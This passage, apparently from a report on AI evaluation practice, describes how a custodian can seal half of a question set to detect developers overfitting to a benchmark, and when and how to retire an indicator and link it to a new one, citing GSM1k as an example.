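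A custodian could estimate how many decisions an indicator can support by writing 2,000 fresh questions, using half of them for decisions and sealing the rest. After a certain number of decisions, the custodian would give both halves to the latest model. A much higher score on the used half would suggest that the developer had overfitted to those questions. With 1,000 questions in each half, a single model's scores would have to differ by about 3.5 points to stand out from chance. The comparison would not detect a flaw that affected both halves.

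The developer should eventually retire the indicator. A sensible time is after it has guided a major redesign of the training, since its next score will partly reflect that redesign. The developer could then add the old questions to the target indicator, where they might still be useful, and use a new set for the audit. Zhang and colleagues announced in advance the conditions under which they would release GSM1k, so that outsiders could eventually examine the questions. The main drawback of retirement is a break in the trend. To connect the old and new indicators, the custodian must give both to the same models before the old one becomes a target, which means paying for two indicators at once.
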